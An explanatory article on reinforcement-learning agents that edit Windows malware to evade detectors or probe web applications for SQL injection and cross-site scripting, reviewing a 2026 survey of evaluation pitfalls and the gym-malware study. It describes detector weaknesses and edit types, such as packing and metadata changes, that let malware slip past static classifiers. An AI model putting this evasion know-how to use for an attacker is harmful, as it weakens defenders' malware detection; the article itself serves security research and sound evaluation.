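# Reinforcement-learning agents for adversarial malware and web-security testing: what their reported success measures

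## What the agents do and how their success is counted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent acts on another piece of software, the environment, which returns an observation and a number, the reward. Over many attempts the agent adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick its next action. Since the late 2010s, security researchers have trained such agents for two jobs. The first is to alter a piece of malware step by step until a detector no longer flags it. The second is to compose inputs for a web application until one exposes a flaw that would let an attacker inject code or database commands. Human testers already do both jobs so that companies can find blind spots before attackers do. Researchers hope that a trained agent can work faster, or find things that fixed scripts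 miss.

Papers in this field tend to report success as a single percentage, either the share of samples that got past the detector or the share of flaws that the agent found. That percentage measures the whole system, which includes the learned policy, the changes the designers let the agent make, the information they let it see, the test cases and the number of tries. If the detector is weak or the allowed changes are powerful, the percentage can be high even when the agent has learned hardly anything. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 papers on such agents, lists crediting the whole system's success to the learned policy as one of eleven recurring pitfalls.

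### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually write the agent's task down as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. It has five parts, $(S, A, R, T, \gamma)$:

- $S$, the state space, contains every situation the agent can face. A state might be a list of numbers that describes the current version of a file.
- $A$, the action space, contains the changes or inputs the agent may choose from.
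- $R$, the reward function, assigns a number to each action in each state.
- $T$, the transition function, gives the probability of each possible next state, for every state and action.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

At step $t$ the agent observes state $s_t$, picks an action $a_t$, collects a reward $r_t$ and moves to state $s_{t+1}$. One complete attempt, from a fresh start to some end condition, is an episode. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected discounted return:

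$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The sum adds up the rewards of an episode, each multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every step before it arrived. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance in the policy and the environment. According to Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor keeps the sum finite when an episode could go on forever and favors rewards that come soon. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so evading a detector with 15 edits scores slightly higher than doing it with 17. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward would count, which gives the agent no guidance on earlier edits if only the last one is rewarded.

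The Markov assumption is that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. File editing fits this assumption fairly well if the state describes the file completely, because the detector scores the file and not its history. Web servers fit it less easily. Erdődi and Zennaro (2020), in *Modelling web hacking for reinforcement learning*, begin with capture-the-flag contests, in which a competitor proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden string, because such contests have a clear goal and end. They first treat the contest as a game between attacker and server. They then drop the server as a player, since a static server only reacts, and put its internal logic into the transition function. The state has to include whatever earlier visits changed on the server, and the transitions have to involve chance, because networks fail and some servers behave randomly.

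The agent rarely sees the server's true state, though. This condition is called partial observability, and the version of the model that allows for it is a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent receives only an observation $o_t$ of the true state $s_t$, and several true states can produce the same observation. For example, two web pages may return the same error message although one strips a single character and the other rejects the whole request. The right next action differs, but a policy that uses only the latest message can't distinguish the two cases. Ideally, the agent would keep a probability for every possible hidden state and update it after each observation, a computation that Murphy calls "wildly intractable". In practice, designers give the agent its last few observations or use a recurrent neural network, whose internal memory summarises what came before. Designers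 can also create partial observability by accident if they give different inputs the same description.

### How the agents learn

Value-based methods learn a number $Q(s,a)$ for each pair of state and action: the discounted return to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as it can from then on. Given good estimates, the policy is simply to take the action with the highest $Q$. The classic method, Q-learning, starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every step:

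$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\eta$ is a small learning rate. Suppose the estimate for some edit is 0.50, the edit brings no reward, and the best next action has an estimate of 0.80. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the target is 0.72, and with $\eta = 0.1$ the estimate rises to 0.522. Over many episodes, these updates spread the final reward back to the early actions that made it possible. The agent occasionally picks a random action to keep exploring. Early versions stored the estimates in a table. Deep reinforcement learning instead uses a neural network, which also gives estimates for states that never came up in training, but learning can become unstable.

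Actor-critic methods train two functions together. The actor is the policy, which assigns a probability to each action. The critic estimates $V(s)$, the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy. After each action, the algorithm compares the outcome with the critic's estimate. The difference is an estimate of the advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average choice in that state. If it is positive, the algorithm makes the action more likely. Using the episode's raw return instead would also credit the action for luck and for the effects of other actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives much lower variance as the reason for adding a critic. Proximal policy optimisation, a popular actor-critic method, also limits how far one update can move the policy.

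A bandit problem is a simpler model in which the agent's actions earn rewards but do not change the situation it faces next, so it only has to learn which actions earn the highest rewards. If a bandit algorithm does as well as a full reinforcement-learning agent on a task, that is decent evidence that the task did not require planning ahead.

### Editing malware until a detector misses it

A malware detector labels a program malicious or harmless. It usually does this by computing a score and flagging the program if the score reaches a threshold. Whoever deploys the detector sets the threshold, trading missed malware against false alarms.

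Static detection examines a file without running it. *FDM* (2026) lists the usual features: imported and exported functions, section headers, text strings and other metadata. These are easy to extract from Windows programs because they share a file layout, the Portable Executable format, and researchers have trained classifiers on such features since at least 2001. EMBER, a widely used public dataset, covers 1.1 million files and describes each by eight groups of features, including statistics on the raw bytes. *Trident* (2026) explains that a major advantage of static detection is avoiding the need to run malware, which takes time and an elaborate set-up to do safely. However, attackers can manipulate static features more easily. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) cites an experiment by Moser and colleagues in which obfuscation, the rewriting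 of code to make it hard to analyse, defeated both virus scanners and a static detector.

Dynamic detection runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated and monitored environment, and judges it by its behaviour there, such as which files it opens, which settings it changes and what it sends over the network. Hiding harmful behaviour is harder than hiding harmful-looking bytes, but still possible. According to *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026), one run may show only some of a program's possible behaviour, some malware detects the sandbox and stays inactive, and sandboxes cut every run short to save computing time. Used alone, dynamic detection often does worse than static detection. It is better suited to use after a static detector, as a final check on the programs that got through.

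An agent that attacks either kind of detector starts each episode with a sample that the detector flags. The state describes the sample, and the actions are a few kinds of edits, such as additions to the file or changes to its structure or metadata. The environment applies the chosen edit and runs the detector again, and the episode ends when the score falls below the threshold or the agent runs out of edits. An agent that sees the score can learn from every small drop. If it sees only the label, the reward stays at zero until it succeeds, so it has to find a working sequence by chance before it can learn anything. Designers can add rewards for partial progress, but this sometimes backfires. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly rather than to win.

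An edited sample also has to remain malware, because a detector that passes a broken file has made no mistake that matters. *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* (2025) defines successful adversarial programs as ones that evade detection without any change to their original function. This second requirement, functional validity, has to be checked separately. The check is harder in a system that McFadden and colleagues re-ran, where the agent edits the report of a sandbox run instead of the program. It then has to establish whether any real program could have behaved as the edited report describes.

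### Finding injection flaws in web applications

MITRE, the American non-profit behind a public catalogue of software flaws, ranks cross-site scripting and SQL injection as the top two in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). Both arise when an application treats a visitor's text as code.

In cross-site scripting, the application puts that text into a web page without neutralising the characters that a browser reads as code. Another visitor's browser then runs the attacker's script as if it came from the site. MITRE's *CWE-79*, the catalogue entry for the flaw, distinguishes three variants. In the reflected variant, the server returns the text immediately in its response. In the stored variant, the application saves the text, for instance in a forum post, and serves it later. In the DOM-based variant, named after the browser's internal model of the page, a script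 already running in the browser inserts the text. The most common attack steals the cookies that keep a user logged in.

SQL is the language applications use to query databases. An application with an injection flaw builds its SQL command by inserting a visitor's text directly into it, so certain text can change the command. MITRE's *CWE-89* explains that an attacker may then be able to read, alter or delete data, or log in without a password.

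Applications sanitise input by removing or rewriting anything dangerous in it, but this is easy to get wrong. For example, the apostrophe in the surname O'Reilly has a special meaning in SQL. A filter that strips it stores the wrong name, but one that lets it through relies on later code to handle it safely. Lists of forbidden input also miss some dangerous cases. For SQL, MITRE prefers parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data. Against cross-site scripting, it recommends encoding special characters on output so that the browser displays them instead of running them as code. Many applications do neither consistently, which leaves flaws for a tester to find.

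Conventional scanners send predefined requests and look for responses that suggest a vulnerability. Erdődi and Zennaro criticise them because a human has to review the findings and the tools do not learn from earlier cases. A reinforcement-learning agent instead builds its input piece by piece. The state describes the input so far and may also include the application's response to it. Each action adds, replaces or re-encodes a piece, and the environment sends the result to the application. The agent is rewarded when the input takes effect, for instance when a harmless test script runs in a browser. In grey-box testing, the agent also gets some inside information, such as the database's logs, but not the application's source code. The case for learning is strongest when the application sanitises input, because each response can reveal a little about what the filter does.

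### The measures

The evasion rate is the share of initially detected samples that the detector misses after the agent alters them. Suppose a detector misses 100 of 1,000 malware samples before alteration, and an agent gets 450 of the other 900 past it. The evasion rate is 50%. Counting all the missed samples out of 1,000 would give 55%, wrongly crediting the agent with the 100 that the detector had already missed. The rate also depends on the detection threshold, because a stricter detector flags more samples at the start and is harder to evade on each.

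Web-testing agents are usually judged by how many vulnerabilities they find. On a benchmark, a collection of deliberately vulnerable applications, researchers know the total and can report the percentage found. On a real site nobody knows the total, so researchers can only report a count, which should include each vulnerability once, however many inputs trigger it.

The term "false positive" has two uses here. For a malware detector, it means a harmless file labeled malicious, and for a web-testing tool, it means a reported flaw that does not exist. A web-testing tool that reports suspicious responses without confirming them can inflate its number of findings, which a person then has to check.

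The number of requests an agent sends, or of queries it makes to the detector, measures its effort. A real target may block a visitor after a few hundred unusual requests, and McFadden and colleagues list unlimited query budgets among the assumptions that fail in practice. Papers often report the queries per sample after training but give less detail about the queries used during training, which can be far more numerous.

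None of these measures separates the learned policy's contribution from that of the rest of the system. To do that, McFadden and colleagues recommend a baseline that chooses actions at random, with the same environment, available actions and query budget as the agent. For comparisons with other methods, they ask that both methods have the same information and possible actions. Otherwise, one method can outperform another because it has better information or actions rather than because it learned more effectively.

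### An invented example: 60 against 50

A trained agent might evade a detector on 60 of 100 held-out samples (ones not used in its training), while choosing at random among the same edits evades the detector on 50.

Randomly chosen edits get 50% of these samples past the detector. Because this involves no learning, the result is about the detector and the edits, and someone who wants to fix the detector should probably start there and ignore the agent for now. The 60% rate fairly describes how the complete system performs on these samples, which may be all a defender needs to know to judge how much malware such a system could slip through. It is weak evidence that the agent has learned to evade detectors, since random choice achieves five-sixths of that rate.

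The claim about learning rests on the gap of 10 points, and 100 samples are not many. If the two results came from separate sets of 100 samples, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.07,$$

and the 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about −4 to +24 points. Zero is inside it. Testing both policies on the same samples can help, but how much depends on the overlap. If 45 samples fall to both, then 15 fall only to the agent and 5 only to random choice, and the interval shrinks to between 1.5 and 18.5 points. If only 30 fall to both, the split is 30 against 20 and the interval is as wide as before. A paper that prints just the two totals leaves its readers unable to tell which case they are in.

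These figures come from one trained agent. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot between training runs, even when only the random starting point differs, so McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Suppose four more runs produce agents that evade on 52, 47, 63 and 53 samples. The average over all five is then 55, with a 95% interval from about 47 to 63. The original agent did evade on 60 samples, but it came from a lucky run, and the interval for the average includes the baseline of 50.

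Counting only the files that still work can reverse the ranking. If the agent produces 60 evasive files and random choice produces 50, but 20 of the agent's files and 5 of the others no longer work, random choice leads by 45 to 40.

The agent and random choice must also get the same number of attempts at each sample. Random choice needs no training, so it would be natural to use the time saved for a second attempt. If random edits have a 50% chance of evading the detector on every sample, a second attempt raises the average number of evasions from 50 to 75 of the 100 samples. If random edits always work on half of the samples and never on the other half, a second attempt adds nothing.

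## A 2026 review of 66 papers and its eleven pitfalls

McFadden and colleagues counted how often published papers leave questions like these unanswered. They searched Google Scholar in April 2025, then searched again in December and added the digital libraries of IEEE and ACM, two professional bodies that publish much of computer science. After removing duplicates, they had 1,603 papers. They filtered these for significance, keeping 363 that either came from a venue with one of the two top grades in the CORE ranking or came from a reputable publisher and averaged more than ten citations a year. From these they selected the 66 papers whose main contribution was to apply deep reinforcement learning directly to a security problem. This excluded surveys, attacks on the agents themselves, systems of several learning agents, and table-based Q-learning.

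Fifteen of the 66 papers alter samples to evade a detector or a similar target, and ten test software or web applications. The others deal with intrusion detection (15), network defence (7), penetration testing (6) and several smaller fields (13). The review does not break down the pitfalls by field, so its percentages describe reinforcement learning in security as a whole. The rates for malware evasion and web testing could be higher or lower.

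The list of pitfalls came from a first reading of the 37 papers found in April. Two reviewers then independently graded each of the 66 papers on each of the eleven pitfalls as present, partially present or not present. They gave the same grade in 81.5% of the 726 cases. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each reviewer assigned the same mix of grades at random. The review's kappa of 0.712 implies a $p_e$ of about 0.36. It means the reviewers' agreement was 71% of the way from chance to perfect, which is "substantial" on a common scale. They resolved the roughly 134 cases where they disagreed by discussion, and chose the milder grade if the evidence was ambiguous.

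### What the totals add together

Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8 if partial cases are counted as whole ones. The published counts add up to 196 full cases and 186 partial ones, or 3.0 and 2.8 per paper. The percentages that people usually quote from the review also count partial cases as whole ones. For example, the 71.2% figure for unproven convergence combines the 42.4% of papers that showed no convergence with the 28.8% that showed or discussed it in part.

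In the table, MDP stands for Markov decision process. Hyperparameters are the settings that designers choose before training, such as the learning rate.

| Stage | Pitfall | What goes wrong | Full | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | MDP specification | The paper leaves the states, actions, rewards or transitions unclear | 4 (6.1%) | 35 (53.0%) |
| Modelling | Modelling correctness | The model breaks the Markov assumption or does not match the real security task | 17 (25.8%) | 6 (9.1%) |
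| Modelling | Partial observability | The agent cannot see everything that matters, and the designers treat it as if it could | 20 (30.3%) | 20 (30.3%) |
| Training | Hyperparameter reporting | The paper omits settings of the learning algorithm or the neural network | 21 (31.8%) | 24 (36.4%) |
| Training | Variance analysis | The authors do not examine how results differ between training runs | 38 (57.6%) | 6 (9.1%) |
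| Training | Policy convergence | The authors do not show that the policy had settled before training ended | 28 (42.4%) | 19 (28.8%) |
| Evaluation | Application motivation | Neither an experiment nor an argument justifies reinforcement learning over simpler methods | 8 (12.1%) | 21 (31.8%) |
| Evaluation | Gain attribution | Improvements come from information or abilities built into the environment and not from the learned policy | 15 (22.7%) | 18 (27.3%) |
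| Evaluation | Environment complexity | Training and testing take place in a contrived or oversimplified setting | 12 (18.2%) | 15 (22.7%) |
| Deployment | Underlying assumptions | The environment or the training needs something that real use cannot provide | 10 (15.2%) | 9 (13.6%) |
| Deployment | Non-stationarity | The real task changes over time, and the environment does not prepare the agent for it | 23 (34.9%) | 13 (19.7%) |

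The order changes a good deal if only full cases are counted, with unclear specification dropping from fifth place to last and missing variance analysis rising from third to first. The grade "not present" also covers papers to which a pitfall could not apply, so each pitfall may be more common among the papers that could have had it than the table shows.

### Modelling

An unclear specification makes a score hard to check, though it does not change the score. The state was unclear in 22 papers, the transitions in 18, the actions in 14 and the rewards in 10. Suppose a paper states only that its agent gets a reward for each attack it detects and a penalty for each false alarm. If the reward is 10 and the penalty is 1, the agent should raise an alarm whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 1 in 11. If the two numbers are swapped, the chance must exceed 10 in 11. Both agents fit the description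 but would behave very differently. McFadden and colleagues ask authors to define all four components and the conditions that end an episode, in an appendix if necessary, and to publish their code.

Errors in the model itself can raise or lower a score. The score is too high when the reward doesn't match the real goal. For example, an agent that defends a network by locking every account may earn a high reward but leave the network useless. Another error is to treat independent decisions as a sequence. If an agent classifies files one after another, its verdict on one file doesn't affect which file comes next, but the algorithm is designed to learn such effects and may learn accidental patterns. The review recommends bandit methods for these tasks.

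Partial observability usually makes the agent perform worse. In the review's re-run of Link, an agent that searches for cross-site scripting, performance improved when inputs that had shared a description got separate ones. But the problem can go unnoticed if the hidden part of the system never varies in the simulator, because the agent can learn the one response that fits and score well there, then do worse on a system where the hidden part is different. Eight of the 40 affected papers acknowledged the issue but did not address it.

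### Training

Leaving out hyperparameters mainly affects later comparisons. A group comparing its new method with an older agent has to guess the missing settings. A bad guess weakens the older agent and makes the new method look better. The review's minimum list covers the learning algorithm and optimiser settings, the neural network's layers, and the length of training. Of the 66 papers, 21 reported all of these and 21 reported none.

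A single training run can score above or below a method's average, so without variance analysis a published score could be too high or too low. Authors are probably more inclined to write up a good run than a bad one, which would raise published scores. The review's minimum of five runs is partly an accommodation to common practice, since many reinforcement-learning papers use five or fewer. The higher figures of 20 and 50 come from statistical work that McFadden and colleagues cite.

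The benefit of more runs is easy to calculate. If $n$ runs have the average $\bar{x}$ and the standard deviation $s$, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $t_{n-1}$ is a factor that allows for having estimated the spread from few runs. It is 2.78 for five runs and 2.09 for 20. The interval therefore extends 1.24 standard deviations either side of the average with five runs, 0.47 with 20 and 0.28 with 50. The five invented agents of the previous section averaged 55 evasions, with an interval from 47 to 63 that included the random baseline of 50. Twenty runs with the same average and spread would give an interval from about 52 to 58, which excludes it.

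This interval describes the average over many runs. A company that deploys one agent also needs to know how bad a single run can be, and doing more runs does not improve the worst ones. The review therefore also recommends the interquartile range, which is the span of the middle half of the results, and conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst outcomes. For 20 runs at a level of 10%, conditional value at risk is the average of the two worst.

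To show convergence, authors should plot the reward, or a measure such as the evasion rate, during training, with a band showing the variation between runs. Stopping before the curve flattens usually understates what the method can do. But stopping early can overstate performance if the designers watch the test score and stop at a high point that would not have lasted. A flat stretch alone does not prove convergence, since learning sometimes stalls and then resumes. An agent that has not converged may also behave erratically in rare situations, with little effect on its average score.

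### Evaluation

If a paper compares its agent with nothing simpler, its score doesn't support the use of reinforcement learning, even if the score is accurate. Of the 66 papers, 25 had no experimental comparison to support that choice. Seventeen of these gave only an argument for it, and the other eight gave no justification. McFadden and colleagues accept that a fair comparison is sometimes impossible, for instance when researchers have turned a static detection problem into a game between an attacker and a defender, and they then ask for a theoretical reason why the new formulation is necessary. That seems a little lenient, because even when there is no earlier method to compare with, researchers can test the agent against a random policy, which needs only the agent's list of actions.

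Gain attribution is the pitfall that matters most for the systems in the following sections. In the re-run of AutoRobust, which edits behaviour reports, choosing at random from the agent's actions was already a strong attack. The review recommends including a random baseline and reporting gains from better states and actions separately from gains from the trained policy.

The reviewers graded this pitfall more loosely than they defined it. The definition requires the improvement to come from the design and not from the policy, but they marked the pitfall as present when a paper did not clearly show that its agent beat the environment's baseline. The claims about learning in the 15 papers with a full case are therefore unproven, though they may still be true. Six of these papers explicitly acknowledged the problem without trying to separate the causes.

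An oversimplified environment raises the score by leaving out what makes the real task hard. When the reviewers re-ran SQIRL, which searches for SQL injection, it found far fewer flaws on targets that sanitised their input than on targets that did not. The reviewers recommend following the standards of the relevant security field. Other web-testing tools are often tested on live applications, so agents should be too. Where real systems are unavailable, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities is the next best choice.

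### Deployment

Under both deployment pitfalls, a score still correctly describes performance in the laboratory. One of them, underlying assumptions, raises the score by giving the agent resources it would not have in practice. For example, an attack may need unlimited queries, or an agent may need the true label of every file to compute its reward after deployment. The review recommends enforcing realistic limits during evaluation, measuring performance again under tighter limits and noisier information, and listing the access and training budget that a real user would need.

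Non-stationarity means that the rules of the environment change over time. Defenders update detectors, administrators change filters, and attackers adopt new methods. The most common form of this pitfall in the 66 papers was training and testing the agent against the same unchanging opponent. Part of the agent's score may then reflect familiarity with that opponent. McFadden and colleagues suggest varying the opponent and other parameters during training, then testing against strategies the agent has not met.

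### The network-defence experiment

The review's evidence on hyperparameters, turn order and changed opponents comes from MiniCAGE, a simulated company network that the agent must defend. Emerson, Bates and colleagues built it as a faster version of the simulator for CAGE 2, a public challenge in automated network defence (*CybORG++*, 2024). They found bugs in the original simulator. Some of the defender's actions did not work as intended, only certain kinds of attack reliably triggered a penalty, and successful attacks on some machines often did not appear in the defender's observations. Scores from the original simulator may partly reflect these bugs.

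To check the new version, Emerson and colleagues ran six pairings of scripted attackers and defenders in both simulators, for 500 episodes each, and the rewards matched almost exactly. They say these strategies together explore every state and action. That is doubtful because there were only two attackers and three defenders, one of which does nothing. A learning agent could still reach situations where the simulators differ.

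The network has 13 machines. At each step the defender receives 78 numbers that describe suspected attacks, scans and remaining decoys. It can inspect a machine, place a decoy on it, remove an intruder, restore the machine to a clean state, or wait. All rewards are penalties, so a perfect score is zero. The defender loses 0.1 or 1 point for each compromised machine, depending on its importance, 1 for each restoration, and 10 each time the attacker disrupts the most critical server.

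The first experiment trained agents by proximal policy optimisation with default settings and with three variations, each changing one hyperparameter: the learning rate, the discount factor, or the limit on how far one update can move the policy. Each variant had 20 training runs of 2.5 million steps. The final scores differed widely. With the default settings and the changed update limit, the curves had flattened by the end. With the other two changes, they were still rising and varied more between runs, so some of the difference in scores may reflect how fast the agents learned rather than how good they could become. A lucky run could also mislead, because after 500,000 steps the upper end of the interval for the changed learning rate would have ranked second among the four, well above that variant's average.

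The second experiment varied who moved first. An agent trained with one order was tested with the same order, the reverse order, or a random mixture.

| Order in training | Test: attacker first | Test: defender first | Test: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Mixed | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

Agents trained to move first scored −17.2 when they did so and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Agents trained with the attacker moving first lost little when the order was reversed. This is probably because both sides choose their actions from the same snapshot of the network, so a defender who moves second acts on outdated information. Agents trained under that handicap have probably learned to cope with it, and they lose little when the information is current. In the mixed test, agents trained on both orders did worse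 than those trained only with the attacker first.

The preprint's account of this experiment gives "defender first" as the original turn order, but its appendix describes MiniCAGE with the attacker first.

The third experiment varied the attacker. One scripted attacker, B-line, heads straight for the critical server, while the other, Meander, tries to take over the whole network on the way. Defenders trained against B-line scored −19.0 against it and −104.1 against Meander, a drop of 85 points. About half of that drop is because Meander is a harder opponent, since even defenders trained against Meander scored only −61.0 against it. The other half, 43 points, comes from training against the wrong attacker. Defenders trained against Meander scored −79.0 against B-line, 60 points worse than those trained against B-line.

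Defenders trained against both attackers scored −40.2 against B-line and −79.2 against Meander, better than the specialists did against the attacker they had not trained against. In tests with a mixture of attackers, the defenders trained on both scored −60.2, compared with −61.4 for the B-line specialists. McFadden and colleagues report this as an advantage too, but the confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

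### How far to trust the counts

McFadden and colleagues list the 66 papers but don't publish each paper's grades, to keep the review constructive. That is understandable, but nobody outside the team can dispute a grade or look up how a particular malware or web-testing agent did.

Agreement between the reviewers was highest for modelling correctness and variance analysis, at 89.4%. Variance analysis is fairly easy to grade, because a paper either reports several runs or does not. Kappa fell below 0.6 for four pitfalls: specification, partial observability, underlying assumptions and gain attribution. The two reviewers initially disagreed about gain attribution in 17 of the 66 papers. Because they chose the milder grade in ambiguous cases, their final counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

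The average of 5.8 pitfalls per paper is biased in the other direction. The team drew up its list by looking for flaws that recurred across 37 of the papers it later graded, so the list consists of common flaws by design. Some pitfalls also overlap. A paper that describes its state badly can count under both specification and partial observability, and one that shows a single training curve may count under both variance and convergence. The average is a fair sign that problems are widespread, but it can include the same error more than once.

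McFadden and colleagues selected papers by venue and citations, so their sample is not representative of the field. They say this suits their purpose of showing that even prominent work has these problems. But it means the 57.6% figure is not a reliable estimate for all research of this kind. Less prominent papers may well be worse, though the review has no data on them.

The reviewers helped to create three of the four systems in their experiments. Ilias Tsingenopoulos and Fabio Pierazzi worked on AutoRobust, Myles Foley worked on SQIRL, and three other members of the team built MiniCAGE with Harry Emerson. The fourth system, Link, comes from another group. Five of the 66 graded papers also have at least one reviewer as an author. People who built a system are less likely to break it by accident when they rerun it, and their willingness to publish weaknesses in their own work makes the result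 more credible. However, independent groups have yet to repeat these experiments. The team chose the experiments as illustrations, so the results show that a pitfall can change a score by a lot, but they do not measure the size of the effect in a typical paper.

### An earlier review of supervised learning

The review's method follows *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), by Arp, Quiring and colleagues. Pierazzi worked on both reviews. The earlier one covered supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. It looked for ten pitfalls in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences and found at least three in every paper. The most common was sampling bias, where the data do not represent the real problem; 90% of the papers had it at least in part. The next was data snooping, at 73%, where training uses information the system would not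 have in practice, such as the test examples. Another team has since reviewed security research with language models in the same way, in *Chasing Shadows* (2026).

Unlike the later team, Arp and colleagues asked the researchers they criticised to comment. Of the 135 they contacted, 49 replied. All 49 agreed that their paper might have at least one of the pitfalls, but on average they accepted only 63% of the specific findings. Defensiveness may explain some of the gap, and some probably reflects real disagreement over what counts as a pitfall.

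Their experiments strongly support using simple baselines. VulDeePecker, a neural network with 1.2 million parameters, looks for flaws in source code. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, it found 81.8% of the vulnerable code snippets in the test. A linear classifier one-eighteenth of the size found 96.3%. The linear model used only short fragments of code and ignored their overall order, so the network's ability to read whole sequences probably contributed little. In another test, KITSUNE, an intrusion detector made of 13 neural networks, caught 88.2% of malicious traffic at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A rule that used only the number of packets in each ten-second window caught 99.6%. In that dataset, all normal traffic seemed to stop when the attack began, which made the attack unrealistically easy to spot. A random policy can serve as a similar baseline for a reinforcement-learning agent.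 If the random policy scores well, the task may be too easy to show what the agent has learned.

The two lists differ because each kind of system gets its data differently. Supervised learning starts from a fixed dataset, so many of its pitfalls concern where the examples came from and how they were labelled. A reinforcement-learning agent generates its own data by acting, so the later list begins with the environment and adds variation between training runs. But the later list has no counterpart to data snooping. If researchers tested an agent on the same malware samples it had trained on, the mistake would not clearly fall under any of the eleven pitfalls.

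## Gym-malware: the first agent trained against a static malware classifier

In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) presented gym-malware, an environment in which an agent edits Windows malware until a static detector misses it. They believed they were the first to create new evasive Windows malware automatically by modifying program files. They wanted to find a detector's blind spots and collect altered samples for retraining it.

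The gym-malware agent learns only from the detector's label, malicious or harmless. Most earlier attacks on malware detectors needed more information. Some calculated how the detector's output responds to each input feature, which requires access to a neural network's internals and does not work on decision trees. Others needed the detector's score.

### The environment and the agent

The state is a list of 2,350 numbers that describe the file's headers, sections, imported and exported functions, readable strings and distribution of byte values.

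The agent can make about ten kinds of edit. Some add unused material to the file, some change names, header fields or other metadata, and some pack (compress) the whole program or unpack it. The agent picks only the kind of edit, and the environment chooses details such as how much data to add at random. This keeps the list of actions short but leaves part of each edit's effect to chance.

The reward is 10 if the detector misses the edited file and 0 otherwise. An episode ends with the first evasion or after ten edits. Anderson and colleagues kept the limit low because long sequences make it hard to tell which edit produced the reward. In early trials, long episodes also led agents to apply one edit over and over, which would give defenders an obvious new signature.

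The learning algorithm is ACER, an actor-critic method with experience replay, meaning that it stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. During training, the agent explores by Boltzmann sampling, which in its usual form gives each edit the probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the agent explores. With $\tau = 1$, an edit with an estimated value of 5 is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one with a value of 4. At a very high temperature, all edits become nearly equally likely. The paper omits the temperature and the other hyperparameters, but Anderson and colleagues published their code.

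The target was a gradient-boosted decision tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It was trained on 100,000 malicious and harmless files. At the chosen threshold, it detected about 90% of malware and wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless files.

The features the agent observed overlapped heavily with those the detector used. Anderson and colleagues expected this to make their results better than an attacker would probably get in practice. Kozák, Jureček and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, argued that the attack was not purely black-box, because the agent observed the same features that the detector used.

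### Results by type of malware

Anderson and colleagues trained four agents, each on a different collection of malware: a general mix of 50,000 files, 2,600 ransomware files, 1,600 files from the Virut family and 4,100 files from the BrowseFox adware family. They held out 200 files from each collection for testing. As a baseline, they applied up to ten random edits per file in the same environment.

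| Malware | Agent | Random edits | Difference in points (95% interval) | Median edits per success, agent / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General mix | 24% | 23% | 1 (−7 to 9) | 2 / 2 |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% | 3 (−3 to 9) | 1 / 1.5 |
| Virut | 10% | 9% | 1 (−5 to 7) | 4 / 5.5 |
| BrowseFox | 19% | 18% | 1 (−7 to 9) | 1.5 / 2.5 |

The intervals were calculated for this report from the paper's published rates, assuming that the rates include all 200 files and that the two results are independent. If the results are independent, the true intervals would be slightly wider, because the rates cover only the files that were initially detected, and the paper does not say how many there were.

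The evasion rate against this detector depended much more on the type of malware than on whether the edits were chosen by an agent or at random. The agents' rates and the random rates both differ by 14 points between Virut and the general mix.

### How much the agents gained

Each test used 200 files, so a difference of one point is two files. Over all four tests, the agents evaded the detector on about 130 of 800 files, and random edits did so on about 118, or 91% of the agents' total. The difference is 1.5 points, with an interval from −2 to 5. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% power would require about 9,000 files for each policy.

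Comparing the two policies file by file could narrow the interval, but Anderson and colleagues did not report which files each policy got past the detector. The combined gain would be statistically clear only if the agents had also succeeded on at least 106 of the 118 files where random edits worked. That seems unlikely, since even two separate runs of random edits would probably not agree that closely. All four differences favor the agent, but if there were no real effect, four results would still point the same way one time in eight.

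Random edits did well partly because the task gave them many chances. Suppose that one of ten equally likely edits would get a given file past the detector. Ten random choices would include that edit 65% of the time, but three would include it only 27% of the time. A lower limit on the number of edits would have better tested what the agents had learned. In three of the four tests, packing was the most common successful edit for both policies, which suggests that the detector had a weakness that took little learning to find.

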